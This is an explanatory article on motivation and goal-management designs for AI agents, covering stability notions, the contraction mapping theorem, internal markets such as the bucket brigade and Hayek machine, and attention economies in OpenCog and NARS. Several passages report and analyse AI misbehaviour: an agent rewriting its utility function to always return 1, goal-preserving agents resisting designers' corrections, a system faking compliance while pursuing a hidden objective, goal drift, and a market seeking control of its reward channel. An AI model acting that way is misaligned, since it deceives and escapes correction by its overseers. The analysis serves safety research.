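# Motivation and goal-management frameworks for AI agents: internal economies, goal stability and the allocation of thinking

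## What a motivation framework is and what "stable" can mean

A motivation framework is the part of an AI agent's design that determines what the agent pursues and how it divides its effort among its pursuits. An agent is any program that acts on an environment, takes in the result and acts again. Most agents today have no such framework. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, point out that conversational agents mostly run on a large language model alone, and that any motivation they have is implicit in the prompt or the fine-tuning. A framework makes motivation explicit, with variables for the agent's aims, rules that update them, and usually a scarce resource, such as computing time or internal money, for which the aims compete. Researchers have proposed designs of this sort since the 1980s. Many also claim that their design is stable, but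 the word causes confusion because it covers at least four properties that do not imply one another.

### One agent, three goals, one hour

Suppose a research assistant program has an hour of computing time left before its user goes into a meeting. It has three goals: answer the user's question about sleep and memory, check the references in the user's draft, and update its own notes. Done properly, these would take 50, 40 and 30 minutes, or two hours in total.

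A *goal* is a condition or quantity that the agent's decisions serve to bring about or improve. The assistant may also have *needs*, which are quantities it keeps within a target range, as a thermostat does with temperature, rather than maximising. For example, a vague question pushes the assistant's uncertainty out of its target range, and the resulting pressure to act is called an *urge*. Mikeda and Goertzel compute an urge as an importance weight times a nonlinear function of the gap between the need and its target, so that large gaps matter disproportionately more than small ones. If the weight is 1 and the function is a square, a gap of 0.1 gives an urge of 0.01, while a gap of 0.4 gives an urge of 0.16.

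*Modulators* are settings, such as arousal and focus, that change how the agent thinks without changing what it pursues. With ten minutes to the meeting, the assistant might raise its processing speed and skim abstracts instead of reading whole papers, while still pursuing the same question about sleep. Before acting, an agent usually makes an *appraisal* of what the situation means for its needs and goals. Giving each of the three goals a budget and letting them bid for minutes would create an *internal economy*. A *subagent* is a part of the agent with its own preferences, beliefs or budget.

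Suppose that after the meeting the assistant has the night free and has write access to its own code. It might speed up its search routine. It might also delete the goal of keeping notes, which takes half an hour a day and has not pleased anyone. Both are *self-modifications*, which are changes an agent makes to its own program, goals, learning rule or way of accepting changes. The agent that exists after the change is the *successor* of the one that made it, and so is any new agent that the old one builds.

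### Two jobs

The framework has to determine what the assistant pursues and how much thinking each pursuit gets. A design can do one of these well and the other badly.

Suppose the assistant correctly puts the user's question first. After 20 minutes its answer is 80% likely to be right, and another 40 minutes would raise that to 84%. The same 40 minutes would finish the whole reference check. An assistant that keeps working on the question has the right priority but wastes most of its hour. It should track the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus what is lost by spending time on that thinking. Here the loss includes the unchecked references. An assistant can also allocate its time well but have the wrong priorities. If the notes are mistakenly given a weight ten times too large, a perfect allocator will efficiently spend its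 time tidying them.

In some designs, a single number affects both what the agent cares about and how much it deliberates. Mikeda and Goertzel blend a fast path, which acts on the most pressing need, with a slow path, which scores candidate actions against all the goals. The fast path has more influence as urgency and arousal rise, and arousal comes from the sum of the urges. Raising the importance weight on one need therefore makes the agent care more about that need and, other things equal, deliberate less about everything.

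### Four properties under one word

When somebody calls an agent stable, they may mean any of these:

- *Boundedness*: the internal numbers (urges, goal weights, modulators) stay within fixed limits for as long as the agent runs.
- *Damping*: small disturbances die out. Two copies of the agent that start slightly apart, and then receive the same inputs, come back together.
- *Goal stability*: top-level goals stay nearly the same through self-modification, so that a successor keeps the old goal. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, sets a looser target beside it, *moderated goal evolution*, under which goals may change but only at a modest pace.
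- *Absence of goal drift*: what the agent observably does stays on the goal that somebody gave it.

A quantity can stay bounded without being damped. If the share of time the assistant gives to the user's question each day is one minus the previous day's share, then starting from 0.2 the shares alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. They stay between 0 and 1 but never settle. The share for a copy that starts at 0.21 always differs from the original's by exactly 0.01.

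An urge can also be damped without being bounded, though this is less obvious. Suppose an urge keeps half of yesterday's value and adds today's backlog, and the backlog grows by one every day. Starting from zero, the urge runs 1, 2.5, 4.25, 6.125. A copy that starts one unit higher runs 1.5, 2.75, 4.375, 6.1875. The gap between the two halves each day, so the disturbance dies out, but both copies grow without limit.

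An agent can have both of these properties and still lose its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Its *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1. After that, its internal score stays at the maximum whatever happens on the board. The agent is now very stable as a dynamical system, but it no longer has the goal of winning at chess.

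An agent's behaviour can drift from its goal even when the goal it was given stays the same. A language model agent's weights and instructions do not change during a task. Yet in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) measured drift over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and every agent they evaluated drifted more in settings that combined long, changing tasks with adversarial pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents in a stock-trading simulation mostly kept to their goal of maximising profit under direct pressure, but they often drifted too when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Both studies tested behaviour, so they cannot settle whether the agents had an inner goal that stayed the same.

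Mikeda and Goertzel concede that a system might learn to simulate compliance while optimising a hidden objective. Such a system would pass a drift test for as long as compliance served that objective.

### The contraction mapping theorem

Proofs of stability in this field lean heavily on one result, which Stefan Banach proved in his doctoral thesis of 1920. Conrad, in *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*, gives it in roughly this form. Let X be a non-empty set of states with a distance d between any two of them, and let F be an update rule that takes each state in X to a state in X. Suppose that X is *complete*, which means that any sequence of states crowding ever closer together has a limit inside X. Suppose also that there is a single number c, with 0 ≤ c < 1, such that

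$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c \cdot d(x, y) \quad \text{for all } x, y \text{ in } X.$$

A rule of this kind is a *contraction*. By the theorem, F has exactly one *fixed point*, a state that F leaves unchanged, and applying F repeatedly converges to it from any starting state.

If F had two distinct fixed points, applying F would leave the distance between them unchanged, but by the inequality F must shrink that distance, so there can be at most one. Each step is at most c times as long as the one before, so the steps shrink at least geometrically. The states therefore get arbitrarily close to one another and, because the space is complete, converge to a limit. After n steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most cⁿ/(1 − c) times the length of the first step.

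Each condition is needed. The rule F(x) = x/2 on the numbers strictly above zero is a contraction without a fixed point, because the limit, zero, is missing from the set. The single factor c is also needed. Conrad's example, F(x) = x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards, brings every pair of points closer together, but no one factor below 1 works for all pairs, and the values go 1, 2, 2.5, 2.9 and on without limit. Finally, F has to be the same rule at every step. The growing backlog broke this condition, and it is hard for an agent in a conversation to meet, because each new message may change the rule.

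Now let x be the weight the assistant gives to checking references, updated every evening by F(x) = 0.5x + 0.3. Each update halves the distance between any two weights, so c = 0.5. The fixed point solves x = 0.5x + 0.3, which gives 0.6. If the added term is 0.05 instead of 0.3, c is still 0.5 but the fixed point is 0.1.

| Evening | 0.5x + 0.3, from 0 | 0.5x + 0.05, from 0 | 0.5x + 0.05, from 0.6 |
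|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.0875 | 0.1625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.09375 | 0.13125 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two rules meet the theorem's conditions equally well. In Conrad's general case, mx + b is a contraction when m lies strictly between −1 and 1, and it settles at b/(1 − m). The rate of settling depends only on m, but the weight it settles at also depends on b, which the contraction condition does not restrict. If the designer wanted 0.6 and the agent has the second rule, the agent is guaranteed to converge on the wrong weight.

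Resetting the weight by hand would not fix the problem in the last column for long. If the designer set it back to 0.6, the rule, being a contraction, would remove most of that correction within a few evenings, as it would any other disturbance, so a lasting fix has to change the rule itself.

Goertzel bases his metagoals (goals about how an agent's other goals may change) partly on this theorem. MetaMo, the framework that supplies the outer layer of Mikeda and Goertzel's design, requires its whole motivational update to satisfy a relaxed version of the inequality. In both cases, where the fixed point lies is a separate question.

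### Why an agent might guard its goal

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, which would keep their goals mostly stable without outside intervention. An agent chooses actions by their predicted effect on its current goal, and changing that goal is itself an action, with effects over the agent's entire future. A successor with a different goal will do less for the current one and may even work against it, so the agent rejects the change. The transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. A book-lover that foresaw this would have every reason to prevent it.

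Omohundro himself allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, so that the agent scores well by altering that copy. The function might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting an unused portion. Or an agent might add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this to its rivals because a credible threat deters them. He thought the first two unlikely in practice.

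The argument has a larger gap, which Everitt and colleagues made precise. Their formal agents keep their goals only under two conditions: the agent must account for how a self-modification will change its later actions, and it must evaluate the future with its current utility function. An agent that doesn't meet the first condition is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may do so by accident. If the agent instead evaluates each future moment with the utility function it will have then, its best move is to install "return 1". The same chess agent under both conditions would leave the bug alone, since a successor that gives every result the same score would win fewer games. The result also assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions modify it.

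Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent which abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when the failure occurs. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal-preserve" button. She does not press it. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and knowingly puts it out of reach. One of the paper's authors answers that an agent may look ahead with its current goal and still count a later failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal by then.

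The critic seems right about any agent that measures its total future success by the goal it holds today. But an agent can be rational or intelligent without evaluating the future that way. Designs with several needs and shifting weights complicate the question further, since they may contain no single utility function to protect. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences over time, because an agent with circular preferences (Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, Chicago over Memphis) can travel in circles, spending resources and gaining nothing. But he was predicting where such systems end up, so a designer cannot assume that a given agent's preferences are already consistent.

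An agent driven to preserve its goal will also preserve any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with their own well-behaved agent. If its designers specified the initial utility function wrongly and want to change it, the agent will resist. If the agent is supposed to learn its values by letting its utility function change with experience, it will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning.

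## Internal markets: the bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

The oldest internal economies come from work on *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which of an agent's earlier steps deserve credit for a later success. Suppose the research assistant searches a library, reads a paper and writes an answer, and the user rewards only the answer. If the assistant credits only the last step, it will never learn to search. A central program could record the whole sequence and divide the reward among the steps. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed a method that needs no central program, because the steps pay one another.

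### The bucket brigade

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes the method for programs made of many condition-action rules, which trigger one another by posting messages. Each rule has a *strength*, a number that serves as its money, and bids and payments are just arithmetic on these numbers. When the conditions of several rules match, each bids a fraction of its strength (a larger fraction if its condition is more specific), and only the highest bidders act. A rule that acts loses its bid, and the rules whose messages triggered it share the payment. When the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment divide it equally.

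Suppose three rules, Search, Read and Write, fire in that order. Each starts with 100 units and bids a tenth of what it holds, and Write receives 50 when the user approves the answer. In the first round, Search pays 10, which no other rule receives. Read pays 10 to Search, and Write pays 10 to Read and receives the 50. Search and Read end the round with 100 each, and Write has 140. In the second round, Write bids 14, so Read ends with 104. In the third, Read bids 10.4, so Search makes its first profit.

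| After round | Search | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 10 | 128.1 | 205.6 | 360.5 |
| 50 | 455.3 | 486.5 | 497.9 |
| Limit | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Write's strength changes each round according to F(x) = 0.9x + 50, a contraction with factor 0.9 and fixed point 500. Read moves a tenth of the way towards Write's strength in each round, and Search moves a tenth of the way towards Read's. Once the strengths settle, every rule pays 50 and receives 50. If the rules bid a fifth of their strength, they would settle at 250 units each but still bid 50. The settled bid is therefore the useful number, since it equals the reward that the rest of the chain will bring in.

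The reward takes about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps back. Holland pointed out that a rule that stays active for the whole sequence can shorten this delay. His example is a "going home" rule that is active from departure to arrival. It collects the reward at the end, so on the next trip it pays more to the rule that started the journey.

### Earning without contributing

Holland also considered a parasite, a rule that posts the message that Write responds to without first getting a paper open. Write needs both the message and an open paper, so it usually fails to fire and the parasite earns nothing. The parasite keeps paying its bids until it is too poor to compete. But Holland left aside the case in which a useful rule and a parasite are active together.

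Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, trace much of the later trouble to rules that are active together. These rules share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm. Suppose a rule called Decorate fires alongside Write and adds clutter that cuts the user's reward from 50 to 40. Each rule receives 20, so Decorate settles at 200 units, although the agent would do better without it. In practice, systems of Holland's type rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

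Holland's scheme also allowed money to be created from nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber prevented this in a 1987 design, but according to Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), parts of that system could still steal from one another.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's remedy was to conserve money and give everything an owner. He called the system the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and published the first version in 1996. Baum (1999) reported in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that the machine had learned to solve block-stacking problems of any size, given some simple features of the problem and rewards for partial progress. He and Igor Durdanovic developed further versions.

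In the 2000 version, each subagent is a small program with some wealth, and the subagents trade a single good, the right to act on the world and collect the proceeds. At each auction, every subagent simulates its program on the current state and computes a number that is in effect an estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids that number or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller. The winner pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winning bid. The current owner can keep the right by outbidding the others, and it loses no money by doing so because it pays itself.

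When a subagent has more than ten times a fixed starting sum, it creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy the starting sum, and takes a share of the copy's profits. The system deletes any subagent whose wealth falls below its initial capital. Each subagent also pays a small tax on every instruction it runs, so subagents pay to think as well as to act.

Payments between subagents cancel out, so apart from the tax, their total wealth can grow only through rewards from the world. If the existing subagents accept only trades that profit them, a newcomer cannot gain at their expense, so it has to increase those rewards to make a profit. Decorate would have to buy the world and resell it for more than it paid, instead of collecting half of a reward just for being active, and its clutter lowers the resale price.

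The argument depends on traders being rational, but the subagents start as random code. Baum and Durdanovic expected the irrational ones to go broke and tested this experimentally.

### Blocks, cubes and cars

Their main test was a block-stacking problem with four stacks. One stack is a template of n coloured blocks, and the other three hold the same blocks in random order. The system has to copy the template onto the next stack, moving one block at a time, then declare that it has finished. It receives a reward of n for a correct copy and nothing for partial progress.

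After training on problems of gradually increasing size, the system solved 100-block problems almost every time, and the best run solved nearly 90% of 200-block problems with three colours. Hundreds of subagents acted in sequence before any reward arrived. The subagents had evolved into recognisable types. Some cleared away wrong blocks, about a thousand competed to add correct ones, and others declared the job done.

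These results depended on NumCorrect, a function supplied by the experimenters that counts how many blocks are already right from the bottom up, which is very close to a measure of progress. Without it, the system reached about 50 blocks. After the experimenters added a random-choice instruction to the programming language, Hayek evolved the exact function, but computing it was so slow that a week's run mastered only 20-block problems. The competing methods still did far worse. A neural network trained to evaluate positions managed four blocks without NumCorrect and eight with it, on an easier version of the task. Baum and Durdanovic ran these comparisons themselves, so part of the gap may reflect how much effort they put into each method.

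The other tests, Rubik's cube and Rush Hour, were harder. On Rubik's cube, one run learned to undo scrambles of 20 quarter-turns 80% of the time and 30 quarter-turns 40% of the time. Every version stopped improving after a few days, because the next useful piece of code was too long for mutation to find. On Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around to free one of them, the best run could solve nine of the 40 commercial puzzles at once, and all the runs together solved 15. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs without a market, solved none of the full puzzles. In one Rush Hour solution, the winning bids had become fairly good estimates of how close the puzzle was to being solved. They rose from 6.7 to 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13.

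The best evidence for the two principles comes from runs that violated them. When the system chose the winner at random, with probability proportional to the bid, it never solved more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect. When the tax drained money too fast, the population collapsed into essentially random programs. More than once, a bug allowed subagents to create money, and they immediately exploited it and stopped cooperating on the task.

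The system was difficult to reproduce. Kwee and colleagues re-implemented a later version, Hayek4, and concluded that making Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art". Their version had some changes, including a fixed reward and one rule per subagent. They first installed by hand the five subagents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a universal solver. These reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. When the system was allowed to create new subagents, progress slowed sharply, probably because each new subagent's bid was set just high enough to win. When started from scratch, the system typically got stuck at about five blocks.

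They had more success with a small maze in which two positions look identical but need opposite moves, so the agent must remember one bit. The population grew to 1,000 or more subagents, then shrank, and after about 1,000 attempts the eight that remained solved the maze. Their bids had all converged to 100, the exact reward. The block-stacking runs show that the market can fail to find a good set of subagents even when one exists and works when installed.

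### Why truthful bids can be optimal

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) say in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had yet proved that bidding schemes of this kind optimise the agent's overall objective. They give a proof for a scheme that replaces Holland's first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, with a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

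Suppose winning is worth 8 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 5. Any bid above 5 wins at a price of 5, for a profit of 3, and a bid below 5 misses that profit. If the rival bids 10 instead, the bidder can win only by paying 10 and losing 2. Bidding 8 is at least as good as any other bid in both cases, so the bidder doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do.

Chang and colleagues hold one such auction at every step of a task. Each subagent has a fixed operation that it performs if it wins, such as moving right, and it learns only how much to bid. If subagent i wins in state s at time t, its profit is

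$$U_i = r(s_t, i) + \gamma \max_k b^k_{t+1} - \max_{j \neq i} b^j_t.$$

Here r is the reward from the environment, γ is a discount on later income, and b is a bid. The middle term is the highest bid at the next step, which the winner receives for selling the new state. The last term is the price the winner pays.

The proof for tasks with a fixed last step works backwards. At the last step there is no resale, so winning is worth the immediate reward, and the truthful bid equals that reward. At the step before, the subagents can count on truthful bids at the next step, so winning is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. In reinforcement learning this is called the *optimal Q-value*, the expected total reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. If every subagent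 bids its Q-value, the subagent with the best action bids highest, and the society acts optimally.

Truthful bidding is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no subagent can gain by changing only its own. The theorem assumes that each bidder sees the full state and maximises only its profit from the current sale. It also places no budget limit on bids, whereas Hayek's subagents cannot bid more than they own.

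The Vickrey rule breaks Baum's principle that money must be conserved. If the two highest bids are 10 and 6, the buyer pays 6 but the seller receives 10, so the auction creates 4 in new money. This can inflate prices further back in the chain. Chang and colleagues fix this by giving every subagent a duplicate with the same operation. The duplicate has the same Q-value and so makes the same truthful bid. The two highest bids are then both 10, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

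Chang and colleagues also use duplicates to prevent bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one subagent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and earns 1. The second could win only by paying 100, so neither has any reason to change, and the auction keeps choosing the worse action. Duplicates that bid independently do not rule this out, because with bids of 100, 0, 0 and 0, every loser would still have to pay 100 to win. In the main experiments, however, the duplicates shared one bidding network, so a subagent that learned to bid 100 would tend to face a copy bidding about 100 and have to pay that much. They also tried separate networks and found little difference in overall performance.

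### Tests of the auction design

The experiments were small, with results averaged over three or five runs. In a single-step task with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the society with duplicates learned bids closer to these values than the other societies did. In a second task, the reward was 0.8 for reaching the right-hand end of a row of states, and no society without duplicates learned the best policy. Under the first-price rule without duplicates, bids fell almost to zero because each winner had learned to pay as little as possible.

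Duplicates alone were not enough either. Each subagent drew its bids from a probability distribution, so two copies could bid differently in the same auction, and the ordinary Vickrey rule still added money to the system. Under that rule, "go left" outbid "go right" in the row task. The version that worked best kept the duplicates but paid the seller only the second-highest bid, so money was conserved exactly. In a larger test, a society with duplicates learned to rotate and shift images of handwritten digits until a fixed classifier could read them, with an average score of 0.933 out of 1.

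All these results describe what the subagents would do at equilibrium, or what they did in particular runs. Chang and colleagues left the learning dynamics as an open problem, and *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) still lists conditions for convergence and optimality among the theory the field most needs. The paper also proposes a market that divides the state into separate goods, so that a subagent has to price only the parts of the world it uses. But equilibrium prices for many goods are often intractable to compute, and the paper's definition of this market assumes a procedure that finds them.

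### Markets of language models

Two 2026 papers use language models as the agents in the market. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuild the Hayek machine from subagents that share one frozen model but have different prompts. The winner of each auction pays the previous winner, every subagent pays rent between tasks, and subagents with new prompts replace bankrupt ones. The system sets each new subagent's bid just above its competitors' bids, which guarantees it one trial, and never changes the bid afterwards. Subagents therefore don't learn to bid truthfully, and the Vickrey theorem does not apply. Bids can come to reflect value only because subagents with unprofitable bids are eliminated.

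On a set of mathematics problems, the best run of a population based on Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone without restrictions on its role or output. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the single model. Raising the rent, or changing the rewards in either direction, lowered the average to between 39.0% and 41.8%. Results on other tasks were stronger. On a task of reducing data-transfer costs, the average cost over three attempts was 673, against 930 for a competing evolutionary method.

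Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object to the use of duplicate bidders. If the winner has an exact copy in the auction, it pays everything the state is worth to it and earns nothing, so an independent firm would have no reason to take part. If a step has only one bidder, the price collapses and the bidders who handled earlier steps go unpaid. They study auctions where rivals are similar but not identical, and find that bidders can make a profit while the market still solves most tasks.

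The objection is weaker for an economy inside one agent, because the designer owns all the parts and can copy them freely, and the parts cannot leave. Zero profit would still be a problem in a design like the Hayek machine, where profit determines which subagents reproduce.

Dropping the duplicates can also make the market choose a worse route. In the first-price auctions that Gemp and colleagues favour, bidders must *shade* their bids, bidding less than the state is worth to them. Suppose everyone bids 80% of value and there are no running costs. On a three-step route to a reward of 50, the last subagent bids 40, the middle one 32 and the first 25.6. A rival with a one-step route to a reward of 35 bids 28 and wins, so the market earns 35 instead of 50. Strong competition limits this loss, but the auction no longer ensures truthful bids.

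### The reward comes from outside

Even where the Vickrey theorem fully applies, "optimal" means optimal for the reward r that the environment gives, and the market has no other standard of value. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, a society learned to reach a green goal, and the experimenters then moved the reward to a blue one. The society switched faster than a conventional learner with the same skills. This is useful when the new reward is the right one, but the society would have switched just as fast if someone had moved the reward by mistake.

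Suppose the research assistant earns 50 whenever the user approves an answer, and the user cannot tell a false citation from a true one. A subagent called Check could verify the citations at a cost of 5 in computing time. Checking first is worth 45 and sending the answer immediately is worth 50, so Check loses every auction if bids are truthful. If a Hayek machine forced Check to act a few times, it would go broke, and the market would remove the one part that served the user's actual goal. Conserved money and property rights do not prevent this, because Check fails without anyone stealing from it.

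The bidders' short-sightedness does not help either. Each subagent considers only its current sale, but prices pass the value of distant rewards back to earlier moves, so the market as a whole behaves like a far-sighted maximiser of reward. If a long sequence of moves leads to control of the reward channel itself, as with the chess agent and its faulty interface, the first move has a high Q-value, and the subagent that can make it will bid high.

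## Attention as currency: OpenCog, NARS and the price of thinking

The subagents in a Hayek machine bid for the right to act. OpenCog, an open-source artificial general intelligence project started by Ben Goertzel, uses internal money at an earlier stage, to decide what to think about next. Its memory stores facts, concepts, goals and procedures as *atoms*, the nodes and links of one large network, and there are far more ways to combine them than the system has time to try. *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) describes a scheme called ECAN, in which atoms earn and spend a currency that buys attention.

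### Wages, rent and the focus

Each atom has two balances, in separate currencies. *Short-term importance* governs how much processor time the atom gets now, and *long-term importance* governs whether the system keeps it in memory. An atom storing the time of today's meeting might have high short-term importance but low long-term importance. The atoms with the most short-term importance make up the *attentional focus*.

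A central bank holds the rest of the money. When an atom is useful to a process such as logical inference, the bank pays the atom a wage in both currencies. Atoms pay rent back to the bank. Suppose the research assistant stores a fact about a sleep study with a short-term importance of 100. Each cycle, the fact pays 10 in rent and earns 6 in wages, so after ten cycles it has 60 left. If 60 is the threshold for the focus, the fact will drop out in the next cycle unless its wages cover its rent. The bank has gained 40 units that it can pay to other atoms.

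Constant rent is a simplification. In the published rule, an atom with importance s above zero pays

$$\text{rent}(s) = R \cdot \max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{20s}{m}\right),$$

where R is a constant and m is the highest importance that any atom has had recently. Important atoms pay more, and atoms below a twentieth of m pay nothing. Suppose m stays at 100 and R makes the rent on 100 units equal to 10. The rent on 60 units is then about 8.3, so the fact loses money more and more slowly. It falls below the threshold in the thirteenth cycle and eventually settles near 30, where its rent equals its wage of 6. With a wage of 9 it would settle near 74 and stay in the focus for as long as the wage lasted.

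Atoms also pass importance to one another along *Hebbian links*. The strength of a link from A to B estimates the probability that B is in the focus when A is, and the system strengthens the link when both are important at the same time. A parameter caps the share of its importance that an atom can give away. Suppose the cap is 20% and the fact, still at 100, has links of strength 0.3 and 0.5. These add up to more than the cap, so the system scales them down to 0.075 and 0.125. The fact sends out 7.5 and 12.5 units and keeps 80. A follow-up study can therefore enter the focus before any process has used it, because it has often been important alongside the first study. Unlike Holland's bucket brigade, which passes credit back only to the rules that set up the next step, Hebbian links carry importance to whatever tends to be in the focus at the same time, whether or not it helped.

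Spreading moves money between atoms, and wages and rent move it between atoms and the bank, so the total stays fixed unless the controller creates or destroys money. If the atoms together hold too much or too little, the system can adjust the rent or charge every atom the same tax.

### Does the economy settle?

A fixed total does not by itself keep each balance within limits, because the equations allow negative balances. One atom could hold 1,000 units while others were far below zero. Ikle’ and colleagues use the contraction mapping theorem to prove a stronger result, that the dynamics converge to a fixed point for suitable parameters.

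They begin with a function f, which adds an atom's wage to its importance and subtracts its rent. They then apply

$$g(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(k(s-b)) + 1\right),$$

where b is the boundary of the focus and k sets how sharp the boundary is. The slope of g is never more than k/2, so when k is below 2 the combined function brings any two values closer together.

The proof does not show that the network converges. Earlier in the paper, g(s) is the probability that an atom with importance s spreads any importance in that cycle, not the rule by which importance spreads. Applying f and then g therefore produces a probability, when the proof needs the atom's next importance. The proof also leaves out the matrix that moves importance between atoms, and it holds wages constant, although in a working agent they change with every new task.

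Ikle’ and colleagues designed a second version around a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that the update never increases, to show that the system settles. This quantity is the average gap between what an atom receives and what it pays. After collecting rent, the system gives welfare to atoms in deficit, and after paying wages, it taxes atoms in surplus. With the right parameters, the gap shrinks until no atom makes a profit or a loss. The researchers outlined this proof and left the details for later. They also warned that convergence is not always desirable. It suits a memory that has to settle on one stored pattern, but an assistant in conversation has to shift its focus when the user changes the subject.

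### Experiments and the move to MeTTa

The experimenters first tested the network purely as a memory. They stored patterns by stimulating groups of atoms, then gave the network noisy versions to complete. It could store about as many patterns as a *Hopfield network* (a standard neural model of memory) with the same numbers of nodes and links, but only when they tuned the focus to be large enough to hold a whole pattern.

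*Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Belayneh, Iklé and colleagues, 2014) later tested whether attention helps reasoning by pairing ECAN with OpenCog's logic engine on two standard problems. The paper reports that ECAN "offers little added value" on these problems, which were small enough for the engine to solve unaided.

In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested ECAN, OpenCog's attention-allocation system, on the problem of working out who smokes from facts about smoking and friendship. They made the problem harder by adding irrelevant smokers, each with five random associates, and let the logic engine choose its starting points according to short-term importance. When the engine reached a surprising conclusion, the atom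 for that conclusion gained importance, which then spread to related atoms. As the irrelevant facts multiplied, the number of cycles needed to reach the right conclusions stayed in roughly the same range over 100 runs. Without ECAN, the engine failed to find the conclusions once there was any appreciable noise.

The comparison shows that some guidance is better than none on what the experimenters call a toy problem, but not that wages and rent work better than a simpler filter, such as preferring facts about the people named in the question. The experimenters also had to fix the economy to get this result. With a fixed threshold, the focus sometimes grew so large that noise swamped it, so they capped it at 30 atoms. The system also became erratic when rent and wages drifted apart until the bank's reserves were far from normal, so they rebalanced the two in every cycle.

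OpenCog has since split into a maintained core and a successor, Hyperon. By May 2024 OpenCog listed the original attention code among its abandoned components, and data-routing tools had replaced the old "attention bank" in the maintained core. Hyperon, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents as a redesign from the ground up, uses a new programming language, MeTTa. All the experiments above ran on the old system, so they do not validate a MeTTa version of ECAN. According to a report on porting a different system, Pei Wang's NARS, MeTTa in early 2024 also had no efficient structure for finding the highest-priority item in a collection. A program that has to maintain a focus does this constantly.

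### NARS: competition without a bank

Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on the assumption that an agent never has enough knowledge or computing power for all its tasks. In *NARS implementation in MeTTA*, Isaev (2024) turns this into three requirements: the system must work within fixed limits on memory and processing, accept new information at any moment, and finish every reasoning step within a fixed fraction of a second.

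In NARS, beliefs, goals and concepts each have a *priority* and compete for a limited number of places. Isaev's version has room for 100 recent beliefs, 100 goals and 100 concepts in the focus, with 10,000 more concepts in long-term memory. In each cycle it combines the highest-priority belief with every concept in the focus and gives each conclusion its own priority. It then raises a threshold until each collection is back to its permitted size. NARS has no bank or fixed stock of money, whereas in ECAN an atom can gain only what the bank or another atom gives up. Only the ranking matters in Isaev's version, so adding the same amount to every priority would change nothing.

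A goal also has a *desire value*, which measures how strongly the evidence indicates that achieving it would lead to a desired state. Priority affects when the system works on the goal, and the desire value affects whether it acts. To pursue a goal G, the system looks for beliefs of the form "if A has just happened and I perform this operation, G will follow". If A has just happened and the belief is well supported, the system has a reason to perform the operation. If A has not happened, A can become a new goal.

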